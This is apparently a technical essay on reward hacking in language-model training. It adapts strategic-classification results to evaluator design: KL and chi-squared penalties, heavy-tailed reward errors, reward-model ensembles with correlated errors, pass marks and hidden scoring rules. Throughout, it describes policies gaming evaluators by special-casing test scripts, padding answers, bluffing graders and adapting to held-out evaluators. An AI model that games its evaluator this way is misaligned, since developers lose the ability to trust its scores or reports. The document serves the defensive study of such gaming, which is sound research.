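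A more capable reference policy may already use the exploit more often, because special-casing a test script takes some skill at working out what the script checks. If a weaker model does this once in a million responses and a better model does it once in a thousand, the cost of always doing it falls from 13.8 nats to 6.9. The better model may also solve more problems honestly, and if honest solutions get the same score, the exploit gains nothing over them. Greater capability should therefore lower the cost of gaming mainly on tasks the model still can't solve honestly. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would take experiments to measure the size of the effect.

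### Why a threshold on cost fails

For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues' best rule accepts whatever is costly enough to reach. It is tempting to apply this to a policy, because always giving response y costs

c(y) = −β ln π_ref(y)

which depends only on the destination. The rule would accept y if c(y) is at least some threshold τ, which is the same as requiring

π_ref(y) ≤ exp(−τ/β)

So the evaluator would accept only responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. In the earlier padding example, with β at 1, the thin answer costs 0.69, the full answer 0.70 and the padded answer 6.9. Any threshold between 0.70 and 6.9 would accept the padded answer and reject the others. Applied to exact texts, the rule would mostly reward length, because every extra token lowers the probability, and it would accept a long string of random characters.

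The threshold works in admissions because qualified people start nearer to it and need less effort to reach it. A policy has only one starting point, so the difficulty of reaching a response can't separate good responses from bad ones unless rare responses tend to be better. That might be true of a hard problem that the reference policy seldom solves, but any particular wrong answer could be just as rare.

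### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit in the worked example scores only two points more than the honest response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and find that the outcome depends on how quickly large scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

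e^(ax) × Pr(score > x) → ∞ for every a > 0

If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct them, pick a high score t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to k/t, for some constant k. These responses then add at least k to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

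(k/t) × ln((k/t) / Pr(score > t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, −ln Pr(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so this expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, which makes the reference policy's average score 1.5. With k = 100, the construction gives these policies:

| t | Share of responses above t | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
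|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | About 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | About 150 | 0.003 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 150 | 0.00004 |

In the last row, all but one response in a million come from the same distribution as before, so average quality barely changes if quality itself isn't heavy-tailed. If the chance of a score above x were e^(−x) instead, the policy in the first row would need a KL divergence of about 100 nats. The formula for the best response also fails under heavy tails, because Z is infinite at every β.

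Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, which write a response one token at a time and are scored on the finished text. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that where training ends up depends on its dynamics. A bounded score rules the problem out. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its scores always have a maximum, but this helps little if the maximum is enormous.

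Errors with light tails are much less harmful if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality then rises without limit as β falls towards zero, if quality has no upper limit. Their printed proof is partly circular, but the result can be argued directly from the formula for the best response. Since exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β), the two factors reweight quality and error separately. As long as both factors have finite averages, quality is distributed exactly as if the developer had trained on quality alone. Suppose quality and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the average score rises by 10 points, of which 8 are error and 2 are real improvement.

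Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the score is correct on average at every level of quality but much noisier for ordinary responses, whose quality is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of these top-scoring responses approaches 0. The limit seems to be 1 instead, because better ordinary responses need smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case average quality stops rising as the score keeps increasing.

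They also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then used an optimisation method to search for token strings with very high scores. The best string was so improbable that using it for just 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give only responses that score in the top one in 600,000 of Llama's own.

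These tests are reassuring about extreme errors in two fairly small reward models, but a sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in a million. The search looked for single strings, which cost the policy far more than an exploit with many wordings. Light tails also don't prevent ordinary gaming. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training hard against small reward models lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because the errors depend on quality. A policy can still special-case a test script that awards only 0 or 1, even though its rewards have no tail.

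### Charging more for rare responses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, minus 1

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that becomes a thousand times more common than under the reference policy counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks from row to row, while χ² grows from about 10⁸ to 10¹².

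Their case begins with a definition of a reasonable proxy. Skalse and colleagues had required a safe score never to reverse the order of two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues ask only for a positive correlation ρ between score and quality across the reference policy's responses, and count a policy as reward hacking if training on the score leaves it worse than the reference. They then prove that

(gain in quality)/σ_q ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in score)/σ_s − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

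where σ_q and σ_s are the standard deviations of quality and score under the reference policy.

To prove the bound, we first rescale score and quality so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let D be the rescaled score minus ρ times the rescaled quality, the part of the score that quality doesn't predict. Under the reference policy, D has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can change the average of D by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any further rise in the score must come from quality, and rearranging gives the bound.

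A designer can therefore maximise the average score minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_s√(1 − ρ²). If this penalised score is higher than the reference policy's average score, quality must have risen. In the padding example, the rule that gives a point per hundred words has a correlation of 0.95 with quality, so λ is about 0.31. The best policy under this penalty gives the full answer 97.4% of the time and the padded one 2.6%, for an average quality of 0.95. With a KL penalty instead, no value of β raises average quality above about 0.68.

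However, the designer has to know ρ, and the responses that lower it are rare. Without the padded answer, score and quality in this example would be perfectly correlated. A sample of 1,000 judged responses has a 37% chance of containing no padded answer, in which case the designer would estimate ρ as 1 and set the penalty to zero. It would be safer to assume a correlation lower than the estimate. The bound may also be too conservative to help, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which score and quality could both rise but the bound never guarantees a gain.

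Their experiments compared penalties in five environments, including a chatbot and a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the measure of true quality and a smaller one supplied the score. The insulin policy's score put too much weight on saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the penalty weight that worked best.

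| Training | Chatbot | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 |

The chatbot results strongly support using some penalty, but only weakly support choosing chi-squared over KL. The results for the two penalties differ by 0.13, and the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best weight, which a developer can't do because the true reward can't be observed. Chi-squared may be easier to use, because it tended to work over a wider range of weights.

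The choice of what to penalize mattered much more in the insulin simulator. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. They estimate the difference with a second network trained to tell the two policies apart. The choice makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but if an agent takes many steps with tools, a penalty on actions alone could barely penalize a harmful change.

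### Choosing a rule when costs are unknown

Strategic classification usually assumes that the designer knows the cost function. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a designer who doesn't know it and must commit to one classifier, with no chance to learn from people's responses. They prove that for any two different cost functions in a broad class, some data can be classified perfectly under either one, but any classifier that is perfect under one may do no better than chance under the other.

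A 10% error in the estimated cost of gaming, in either direction, can lower a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Suppose half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 5, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 4.9. Acceptance is worth 2, and the designer believes that each extra point costs 1. A threshold of 6.95 then seems to separate the groups perfectly, because reaching it would cost qualified applicants 1.95 and unqualified ones 2.05. If a point really costs 1.1, nobody reaches the threshold and the designer rejects every qualified applicant. If it costs 0.9, everybody reaches the threshold and the designer accepts every unqualified applicant.

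Deliberately underestimating the cost, so as to overestimate how much people will game the rule, can still lead to a bad rule. The designer who assumes a cost of 1 when the true cost is 1.1 does this and rejects every qualified applicant. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that responses can also help the designer, because qualified people whom the rule would wrongly reject can move above the threshold and correct the mistake. A threshold that is too high prevents this.

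Small errors do less damage when the data is less contrived. If each class follows a normal distribution centred two standard deviations from the boundary, a designer with the right cost function classifies 97.7% of people correctly. By their formula, misjudging how far people will shift lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points if the error is 0.2 standard deviations, 5.7 points if it is one, and 23 points if it is two. The largest misjudgements come from the features with the lowest cost of change. If acceptance is worth 2, a 10% error in the cost of changing a feature that costs 1 per unit alters the estimate of how far a person can move by about 0.2 units. If the feature costs 0.1 per unit, the same error alters the estimate by about 2 units. A designer with limited time should therefore study the lowest-cost kinds of gaming first.

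The proposed remedy is to list a set of plausible costs and choose the classifier whose worst loss over the set is smallest. For a linear classifier with weights w, the cost function matters only through R(w), the most that anyone would raise their score. If changing feature i costs cᵢ per unit, distances are Euclidean and acceptance is worth 2, then

R(w) = 2√(Σ(wᵢ/cᵢ)²)

At each step, the algorithm finds the value of R(w) allowed by the plausible costs that gives the current classifier its highest loss, then adjusts w to reduce that loss. The loss is not convex in w, because higher values of R(w) help qualified people, so ordinary training could stop at a poor solution. Adding a small multiple of R(w) to the loss makes it convex, and the gap to the best worst-case loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

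Suppose the unqualified applicants in the two-group case are at 4.5 instead of 4.9. A designer who is sure that a point costs 1 could choose any threshold between 6.5 and 7. If the cost could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, only thresholds between about 6.72 and 6.82 classify everyone correctly at every cost in that range. With the unqualified group at 4.9, no threshold does, so the method can only reduce the damage. The method also gives no guarantee if the true cost is outside the assumed range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld offer proofs for linear classifiers but no experiments.

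The designer of an evaluator, by contrast, knows the KL penalty exactly but doesn't know which exploits exist, how likely they are under the reference policy or how well they will score. Suppose an exploit might score up to two points more than an honest response and have a reference probability anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. If it scores the full two points more, keeping its share below 1% requires a β of at least 0.22 at the lowest probability and 0.87 at the highest. But the higher β would also hold back honest improvement. If the reference policy gives a better honest answer 1% of the time, and that answer scores one point above the usual one, it would reach 50% of responses at β = 0.22 but only 3% at β = 0.87.

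### Costs that depend on earlier rules

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) adds that one rule can change the cost of gaming the next. When American colleges stopped requiring standardised tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

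In Alhanouti and colleagues' model, a school chooses this year's rule knowing this year's costs. Next year's costs can take any value in a set that depends on this year's rule, and the school sees them before choosing its second rule. The school picks the first rule to minimise this year's loss plus next year's loss under the worst costs in the set. The researchers simulated this school using published statistics on test scores and extracurricular activities, and compared it with one that ignores how its first rule affects later costs.

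| Errors per 100 applicants | School ignores the effect | School plans for it |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Total | 49.7 | 34.2 |

The school that planned ahead accepted slightly more errors in the first year in return for higher gaming costs in the second. Over both years, manipulation fell from 41.1 cases to 15.7 among unqualified applicants but rose from 11.0 to 23.7 among qualified ones, who therefore bore more of the burden. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumed link between rules and costs. The researchers chose the numerical values for that link themselves, and they drew the second-year costs from the same sets that the planning school had used.

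A training run changes later costs in this way whenever the trained policy becomes the next reference. In the earlier example of repeated runs, the exploit made up 0.7% of responses after the first run, which a developer might reasonably have ignored, and 96% after the fifth. Before adopting a trained policy as the new reference, a developer could compare how often it and the original model produce each known exploit, and keep the original if the rate has risen.

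## Choosing the scoring rule

Estimates of how hard it is to game an evaluator are useful only if they change the scoring rule. A designer can lower the weight of features that are easy to fake, raise the pass mark, require several evaluators to agree, or stop rewarding a feature beyond a certain level. Each defence has a drawback, often that it penalises good responses too.

### Features that are cheap to fake

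Suppose an evaluator scores answers on substance and padding, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 estimated from past data. Padding gets a positive weight because longer answers tended to be better. One unit of effort adds either 0.25 points of substance, which raises the score by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, or 1 point of padding, which raises it by 0.30. A follower with a fixed amount of effort will therefore put all of it into padding.

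To make substance pay better, the designer has to cut the weight on padding below 0.15 or raise the weight on substance above 1.2. If a unit of effort buys a_s points of substance or a_p points of padding, the weights have to satisfy

w_p < w_s × a_s/a_p

If padding becomes ten times easier, so that a unit of effort adds 10 points of it, its weight must fall below 0.015. Length then hardly affects the score, and the designer might as well drop it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict a page's quality, but likes are easy to game, so a ranking that is robust to gaming will give them little weight.

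The sudden switch at 0.15 depends on effort having constant returns. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* works out which linear rules encourage desirable effort for a broad family of cost functions, and shows that finding such rules can be computationally hard. One cost function in that family is the square root of c_s e_s² + c_p e_p², where e_s and e_p are the amounts of substance and padding added. Under this function, followers add each feature in proportion to its weight divided by its cost coefficient (c_s or c_p), so any positive weight on padding produces some padding.

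The KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose substance and padding vary independently among the reference policy's responses, following normal distributions with standard deviations σ_s and σ_p. The policy's best response raises average substance by w_s σ_s²/β and average padding by w_p σ_p²/β. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and β at 0.5, the original weights add 1.2 points of substance and 2.4 of padding. Halving the weight on padding only halves the added padding. So a policy can easily fake a feature that already varies a lot among the reference policy's responses, and a developer can check that variation by sampling.

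A neural reward model has no explicit weight for padding, but the designer can estimate an implicit one by lengthening responses without adding content and measuring how much the score rises.

### Committing to underuse the data

Dropping a feature also throws away whatever it reveals about quality. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight to keep. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. A website has a true relevance η, and its owner has a gaming ability γ. The search engine sees only x, and it sets the website's ranking to b·x plus a constant. Owners manipulate more if the ranking depends more strongly on x, so that

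x = η + m·b·γ

where m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The search engine wants the ranking to be as close as possible to η. If m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in relevance. The second is the error from differences in gaming ability, and it grows quickly with b because a higher b both encourages manipulation and increases its effect on the ranking.

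| Weight b | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the rule to data from before anyone manipulated | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits the rule to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight, allowing for the response | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1.00 |

A designer who starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting gets 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. At 0.68 the rule makes the best use of the data it produces, so lowering the weight slightly makes that use only a little worse. Lowering it also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative, and this gain is much larger than the loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive weight at which refitting settles.

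The designer then has to resist refitting. With b at 0.59, a regression on the new data gives 0.74, and a designer who keeps refitting will drift back to 0.68. Retraining the reward model in iterative RLHF seems likely to lead to the same kind of fixed point. To keep the better rule, developers would have to hold the weight on a manipulable feature below the value that best fits their current data.

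The best weight approaches zero as manipulation gets easier, but fairly slowly. If m is 10 instead of 1, the best weight is 0.16 and the error is 0.77, which is still better than ignoring the data. Here, dropping a feature completely is best only in the limit.

The result requires followers to differ in gaming ability. If every website inflated x by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount and lose nothing. In reward training, the differences would have to come from the responses. Adding 200 words of padding to every answer leaves their ranking unchanged, but padding changes the ranking when some answers are easier to pad than others. An exception to the result arises when the least relevant websites are the best at gaming. Manipulation then narrows the gap between good and bad websites, and if there is only a little manipulation, the best weight can be above 1 because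 a steeper rule restores the gap.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer cares only about accuracy and doesn't mind manipulation in itself. An evaluator's designer has a further reason to give padding less weight, because padding makes answers worse for readers.

### Raising the pass mark

The designer of a pass/fail rule can compensate for gaming by raising the pass mark by the most that gaming can add. Suppose the designer wants to pass answers with at least 6 points of substance, and padding can make an answer look up to 2 points better to the grader. A pass mark of 8 keeps out every answer with less than 6 points of substance.

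However, an answer with 7 points of substance now passes only if it also has a point of padding. In the admissions game, Jury could ignore what gaming cost, because the families paid for the books. In reward training, the padding ends up in the answers that users read. The pass mark of 8 was meant to stop bad answers from passing by adding padding, but it will teach the policy to pad good answers unless the policy can reach 8 points on substance alone.

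How followers respond also depends on how far they are from the pass mark. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can improve, manipulate their features or do nothing. If improving takes moderate effort, it is too much for people far below the pass mark. Some people who would be certain of acceptance if they improved take a chance on manipulation instead, because it takes less effort. A higher pass mark leaves more people far below it. Similarly, if a policy almost never passes a test honestly, training may have nothing to reinforce except exploits.

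### What stricter rules cost good responses

Milli and colleagues measure this cost as the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be sure of acceptance. In the earlier example with six people, raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6 removed the only error but raised the burden from zero to 0.5, because one of the three qualified people then had to incur a cost of 1.5.

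Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general if moving to attributes that make someone more likely to be qualified always takes more effort, and moving to worse attributes takes none. Suppose the institution accepts anyone whose probability of being qualified is at least τ. The most accurate threshold is 0.5 without gaming and some value τ* of at least 0.5 with it. When people game the rule, any rule more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 also has a higher social burden, and thresholds above τ* are worse for both the institution and the people it judges. They argue that institutions should usually choose something between 0.5 and τ*, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the two ends. Levanon and Rosenfeld let the designer control the balance by adding a penalty for social burden to the training loss.

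The burden affects the result of training even though the policy doesn't suffer from it. Suppose the reference policy answers a hard question in four ways: a correct answer without working (40%), a correct answer with working that the grader can check (1%), a bluff that the grader can't tell from a correct answer without working (5%), and an obvious error (54%). A lenient rule gives 1 point to everything except the obvious error. A strict rule gives 1 point only to answers with checkable working.

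| β | Correct, lenient rule | Bluffs, lenient rule | Correct, strict rule | Bluffs, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 9% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 11% | 76% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 99.7% | 0.02% |

The strict rule gives no credit to most of the correct answers that the reference policy already produces. With moderate training, this does far more harm than the bluffs do. With heavier training, the policy learns to show its working, and the strict rule is clearly better. A designer should therefore choose the rule and β together, and expect a strict rule to be worthwhile mainly when training will be heavy.

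Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the gap between groups grows as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with American credit scores. In reward training, the disadvantaged group probably corresponds most closely to prompts whose good answers seldom carry the required signal. For example, a rule that requires checkable working suits mathematics much better than advice on a difficult letter.

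### Requiring several evaluators to agree

Hardt and colleagues' rule for several routes accepts y only if its cost score b₂(y) reaches the threshold s_b for every route, which is the same as requiring

min over all routes b of (b₂(y) − s_b) ≥ 0

A reward-model ensemble can use the same idea. The developer trains several reward models and gives each response the lowest of their scores, so an exploit fails if any one model gives it a low score.

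For example, suppose three reward models score an honest answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and an exploit 1, 1 and 7. The exploit has the higher mean (3 against 2), but the honest answer has the higher minimum (1.8 against 1). An exploit that scores 4 under all three models has both a higher mean and a higher minimum than the honest answer.

The minimum is meaningful only if the reward models' scores share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of one reward model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions, but could stop it from ever giving the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fix this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. In the admissions game, the thresholds s_b set the common zero point.

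*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported an early and encouraging test of ensembles. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses in place of human raters. The researchers then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on those labels. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

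The study compared three ways to combine the small models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. Overoptimisation occurs when the small models' score keeps rising while the large model's score falls. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring one. With this method, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

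Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered quality.

These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles. The large reward model's scores defined true quality, so if it scored padded answers too highly, those scores counted as correct. The experiment therefore couldn't reveal an error that the small models had learned from it.

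Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, when reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time.

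This diversity helped on a summarisation task. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model judged how often that summary beat one from the untrained policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. These ensembles used the mean score. They found the minimum worse overall, although it did slightly better with smaller models on the summarisation task.

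They then identified five habits that policies developed under the ensemble and under most or all of its members:

- answers in the form of lists, which rose from about 8% of the preference data to about 50% of outputs under the ensemble and three of its five members;
- longer summaries, which doubled in length;
- more copying from the source text;
- shorter summaries when training rewarded factual accuracy;
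- fewer numbers in those summaries.

The reward models had learned many of the same associations, so combining their scores didn't remove the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but show too little far from the training data. Training can push the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In terms of Hardt and colleagues' construction, these ensembles had five thresholds, but the same low-effort change could get a response past most or all of them.

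### Why shared errors defeat agreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is its own. If there are J judges and these parts are independent, the mean score has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Taking the minimum score doesn't help either, because c raises every judge's score by the same amount, including the lowest.

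If all the judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between them is ρ, then J judges are worth only

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth about 1.9, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4.

That correlation is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons. The average among Google's Gemini models is 0.40, so using judges from several companies seems to add little independence. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the effective size of a nine-judge panel at two votes.

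Mixing stronger and weaker judges helps more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges on RewardBench, and that adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.83. The same addition raised the figure from 1.96 to 3.11 on a set of safety comparisons. However, the leading models were more accurate than the open-weight models on RewardBench, so adding weaker judges may reduce accuracy.

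Choosing the highest-scoring response magnifies any error left in the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors have light tails and average zero, the top score among K responses exceeds that response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the bound for 1,000 responses is 3.7 with one judge, 2.7 with six judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.42, and 1.5 with six independent judges.

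*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable theorem about averaging. If a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the base model's responses, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. The theorem also gives the rate at which the averaged proxy approaches the true reward as the ensemble grows, but averaging helps only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

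The judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge gives list-form answers 2 points more than they deserve. The scores would be the same if those answers really deserved the extra 2 points. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so the designer needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the judges err.

In their own tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. They also compared six ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of selected answers that were correct by about 3 percentage points. No method clearly beat the plain mean. Using the minimum score selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the mean. The model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts, so this is weak evidence about stronger policies.

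Requiring all the judges to agree also rejects many good responses when their errors are independent. If each of five judges wrongly rejects 10% of good responses, a rule that requires all five to accept will reject 41% of them. Suppose each judge also wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses, and half of those mistakes come from a flaw that misleads all five. The rule will still accept about 5% of bad responses, and training will shift the policy towards that 5%.

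The construction for several routes suggests choosing evaluators by the exploits they block. A test script, a grader that checks the reasoning and a grader that sees a summary with the padding removed would probably block more exploits than five reward models trained on the same judgements. The designer could then use the minimum of the evaluators' scores for serious failures and the mean for ordinary differences in quality, so that one slightly low score doesn't determine the overall score of a good response.

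### Rules that don't always reward a higher signal

Under the rules discussed so far, a higher signal of quality never lowers a response's score. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) shows that under the best rule, it can. In the paper's model, each person can comply with a standard, do nothing or cheat. Complying costs c, which varies between people, and cheating costs a fraction κ of that. The designer sees only a noisy signal, which tends to be highest for people who comply and lowest for those who do nothing. Before people choose, the designer commits to a rule for which signals to reward.

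Without cheating, the best rule always has a single threshold, but it may reward signals below the threshold. In one example, the most accurate rule that rewards signals above the threshold is 85% accurate, and 91% of people comply. A rule that rewards only very low signals is 87% accurate, but compliance falls to 7%. The second rule is more accurate because hardly anyone complies, which makes behaviour easy to guess.

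Penn and Patty prove that such a perverse threshold is never best if the designer meets two conditions. Whatever the verdict, the designer must like compliance at least as much as non-compliance. And for at least one kind of behaviour, the designer must like the correct verdict at least as much as the wrong one. A designer who wants as much compliance as possible meets both. An evaluator's designer usually has this goal, and choosing rules by accuracy instead could lead to a much worse policy.

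When people can cheat, the best rule has either one cut-off or two. A rule with two cut-offs rewards only signals between them or only signals outside them. The designer's gain from rewarding people with signal s is a weighted sum of the probability densities of s under the three kinds of behaviour. If the densities belong to the same exponential family, as normal distributions with equal variances do, dividing the sum by one of them leaves a constant and two exponential terms. That expression can change sign at most twice, so the rule needs at most two cut-offs.

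In one of Penn and Patty's examples, a reward is worth 3 and cheating costs 40% as much as complying. The average signal is 0 for people who do nothing, 1.75 for people who cheat and 2 for people who comply. The last two rows of the table apply Penn and Patty's formulas to two other thresholds.

| Signals rewarded | Accuracy | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.11 (the most accurate single threshold) | 61% | 65% | 35% |
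| Below −0.04 or above 1.28 | 62% | 63% | 21% |
| Above 1.875 | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| Above 3 | 47% | 60% | 18% |

Under the most accurate single threshold, cheating raises the chance of a reward from 13% to 74%. Under the two-cut rule, it raises the chance only from 58% to 72%, because many people who do nothing also get the reward. With less to gain, fewer people cheat, and the signals become easier to interpret.

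The two-cut rule is slightly more accurate, but a designer who wants compliance should choose the threshold of 1.875. No other rule produces more compliance in this example, because this threshold best separates people who comply from people who cheat. If cheating is itself harmful, a higher threshold can reduce cheating too, as the last row shows, but most people who comply then go unrewarded.

Rewarding low signals would be even riskier in reward training. People in the model choose how to behave and then receive a random signal, so they can't aim for the rewarded range. Training acts directly on responses, so if the evaluator rewards those with low signals, the policy will produce more of them.

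A rule that favors a middle range is more useful than a monotone one, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's impossibility result covers only monotone rules. A rule that deducts points for words beyond 300 can score a good answer above a padded one with the same facts, which no monotone rule can do. This works only if good answers rarely need more than 300 words, so the designer may have to set a separate limit for each kind of prompt. A policy could still learn to pad every answer to the limit if the rule rewards each word below it.

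## Deciding whether to hide or randomise the rule

The designs considered so far assume that the follower knows the scoring rule. A designer might instead keep the rule secret, as credit-scoring companies do. Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy is unreliable, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Regulators also sometimes require transparency. Hardt and colleagues do accept that some classifiers may perform well only if nobody can see them. The objection that secrecy is unreliable is much stronger in reward training, because training works by giving the policy information about the rule.

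### What can stay secret during training

A policy can adapt to a scoring rule it has never read, because every score used in training carries information about the rule. Even a pass/fail script reveals up to one bit per response, or up to a million bits over a million responses. Withholding the scores would prevent gaming, but it would also leave the developer with no reward signal to train on.

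Developers can still hide the rule's text. A policy that can read a coding task's test script can special-case the tests more easily than one that has to learn what they check by trial and error. Hiding the script therefore makes the exploit harder to find, but gives little protection once the policy has found it and been rewarded for it.

Developers can measure gaming with a second evaluator that is kept out of training, because the policy gets no scores from it and so can't adapt to it directly. This secrecy weakens as the developer acts on the results. Using the second evaluator once to choose among eight checkpoints reveals at most three bits about it, which is probably harmless. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training rule until the policy scores well on the second evaluator is training the policy on that evaluator too, though indirectly and more slowly.

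### When secrecy makes a classifier worse

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies a bank that designs a classifier to withstand gaming and keeps it secret. Applicants see a sample of other people's features and the bank's decisions about them. They use it to estimate the classifier, then change their own features to satisfy their estimate. The bank assumes that these estimates are close enough to the real classifier for its design to work. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when people respond to their estimates, minus its error rate when they respond to the real classifier. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer errors by publishing the classifier.

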